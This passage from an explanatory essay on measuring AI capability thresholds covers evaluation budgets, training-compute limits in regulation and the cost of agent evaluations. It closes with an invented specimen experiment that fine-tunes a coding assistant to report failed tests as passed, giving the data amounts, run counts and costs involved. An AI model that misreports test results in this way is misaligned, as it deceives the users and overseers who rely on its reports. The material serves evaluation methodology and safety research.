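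In his 2026 conference talk, AI researcher Noam Brown proposes updating the frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. In 2026 slides for a Stanford course, he contrasts safety evaluations that typically cost less than $100 with a state that could spend $10 million. That is 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings. If each doubling kept adding the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as on AISI's hacking challenges, a model that almost always failed in the evaluation could succeed most of the time for the state.

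Nobody can afford to spend $10 million on every test of every model. An evaluator could run a few of the most important tasks at $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and publish a plot of success rate against spending. Readers would still have to extrapolate from $10,000 to $10 million, but they could see whether the curve was rising or flat at $10,000. If it is still rising there, the test has not reached its minimum informative budget.

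### Limits on training compute

Governments also set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. As in a fixed-budget test, the government chooses an amount of compute, but it doesn't measure how the models perform. It assumes that models above that amount may be dangerous. An experimenter who measures a threshold instead chooses a capability and finds out how much compute it takes.

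Epoch AI criticises such limits in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Google DeepMind is one of the developers the limits affect. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. The article gives three reasons why total training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability.

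Some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and received extra training in reasoning, which Epoch AI estimates used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. With that training and more test-time compute, scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. A law based on total training operations would predict nearly the same performance for both models.

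Developers also use compute that the totals leave out. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, if regulators count only the small model's own training, a model that learned from one trained with 10²⁵ operations could appear to have used 3 × 10²³. Rules differ on whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, which made up about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The AI Act counts it, but the US order did not.

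The third reason is that a finished model's abilities depend on its tools and on how much test-time compute its user can afford. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* likewise argues that training-compute thresholds may become less useful for triggering extra scrutiny. It adds that if companies use large amounts of inference during training instead, policymakers may know less about the most advanced models.

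Lowering the limits as methods improve would solve only part of the problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²² in three years. A limit lowered at the same rate would cover a rapidly growing number of models, most of them well behind the frontier by then. Epoch AI also points out that regular updates would be enough only if nothing but pretraining methods were changing.

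Training compute still has practical advantages. Developers roughly know the amount before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it means much the same thing at every company. A measured threshold has none of these advantages, because evaluators can find it only once a model exists and the result depends on their skill. Epoch AI therefore suggests using training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny and adding evaluations to find out what those models can do, which is the step where measured thresholds belong.

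### What the evidence costs

Evaluating AI agents can be expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. Each agent ran only once per task. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

Repeated runs matter because a single run can give a misleading impression of reliability. On τ-bench, performance can fall from 60% in one run to 25% when an agent has to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If every task had a 60% success rate, agents would pass only 1.7% of tasks on the stricter test. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that agents handle some tasks almost perfectly and others badly, a difference the average conceals.

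The price of evaluating one agent also varies widely. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, it ranges from $7.80 to $2,829. On PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers, it is about $9,500. Paying more doesn't guarantee a better score. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. A threshold measured with only the first agent would have been several times too high.

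Raising the same model's reasoning setting can also lower its accuracy, as the leaderboard's organisers found in most of their comparisons. An evaluator who tests only the highest setting may therefore miss that the model can succeed at a lower setting with fewer resources.

Errors in the test environment waste part of the money spent on an evaluation. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40% of runs had such errors. If evaluators count these runs as failures by the agent, the threshold will be too high. They should report the errors separately and repeat the affected runs where possible.

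Evaluators can save much more on some types of test than on others. For benchmarks of simple questions, researchers have cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best general method is to keep only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. General methods save almost nothing on benchmarks that require training a new model for each result.

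These methods are designed to preserve rankings, so they may not preserve thresholds. Dropping the tasks that earlier agents rarely solved is especially risky in a safety evaluation, because those tasks may include the most dangerous ones. It would also remove most of the censored results and make the remaining thresholds look low.

A safer way to save money in a threshold experiment is to start with the budgets that give the most information per dollar. In the earlier bisection example, the success rate followed a logistic curve that reached 50% at 650 training examples. Suppose the experimenter knows how steep the curve is but not where it lies, and the cost of each run is proportional to its number of examples. The information a run gives about the curve's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate at that budget. Information per dollar is greatest at about 516 examples,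 where a third of runs succeed. Runs at 100 or 1,600 examples give only about a twelfth as much per dollar, because the experimenter can nearly always predict the result. The experimenter doesn't know the best budget in advance, but a few cheap runs can find the right region.

Publishing the records of individual runs saves other researchers money. Hugging Face describes a shared format for evaluation results and argues that many groups now pay for nearly identical tests because most reports give only one accuracy figure. If the records include each run's outcome and token use, other researchers can calculate the threshold for a different target without repeating the runs.

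### A specimen report

The report below describes an invented experiment. The researchers want to know how little data they need to train an open-weight coding assistant to tell users that their software passed tests it had failed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Resource and unit | Fine-tuning examples in which an assistant reports a failed test as passed |
| Held constant | An 8-billion-parameter model; 2,000 ordinary coding examples in every run |
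| Success criterion for one run | The fine-tuned model misreports at least 50% of 400 new failed tests |
| Success criterion for a budget | At least 80% of runs succeed |
| Seeds | 10 per budget, and 20 at each end of the final bracket; a new sample of examples for every seed |
| Budgets tried | 0, 50, 100, 200, 283, 336, 400 and 800 examples |
| Bracket | 283 to 336 examples |
| Censored cases | A second model, trained to resist this behaviour: 0 of 10 runs succeeded at 800 examples, so its threshold is above 800 |
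| Tuning effort | Three learning rates and two training lengths, tried on the first model at 100 and 400 examples with three separate seeds (36 runs); no tuning for the second model |
| Elicitation | Training of all the model's parameters; one answer per failed test; no special prompt |
| Invalid runs | Two crashes, both repeated with the same seeds |
| Total spending | $730 for 146 runs: $584 for training and $146 for grading; one week of a researcher's time |

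The full curve for the first model is:

| Examples | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Median share of failed tests misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 1% |
| 50 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 1% |
| 100 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 3% |
| 200 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22% |
| 283 | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% | 54% |
| 336 | 17 of 20 | 62% to 97% | 71% |
| 400 | 9 of 10 | 55% to 100% | 83% |
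| 800 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 94% |

The best estimate is that 336 examples are enough for 80% of runs to succeed. The intervals show how uncertain that estimate is, since even the ten successes at 800 examples are consistent with a success rate as low as 69%.

Readers who need a different criterion can also use the curve. Someone who can train ten models and keep the worst-behaved one may need only 200 examples. At the observed success rate of 30%, the chance that at least one of the ten misbehaves is 97%. If the true rate is at the bottom of its interval, the chance is still 50%. Ten runs would cost about $50, far less than the researchers' $730, because someone who copies the recipe doesn't have to pay for the search. If the behaviour were more dangerous, the researchers might publish the threshold and withhold the training settings.

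The result for the second model is much weaker evidence because the researchers used settings tuned for the first model, so "above 800" may reflect a poor learning rate rather than real resistance. Someone would need to tune the training for the second model and try again with more examples before a developer relied on the result.
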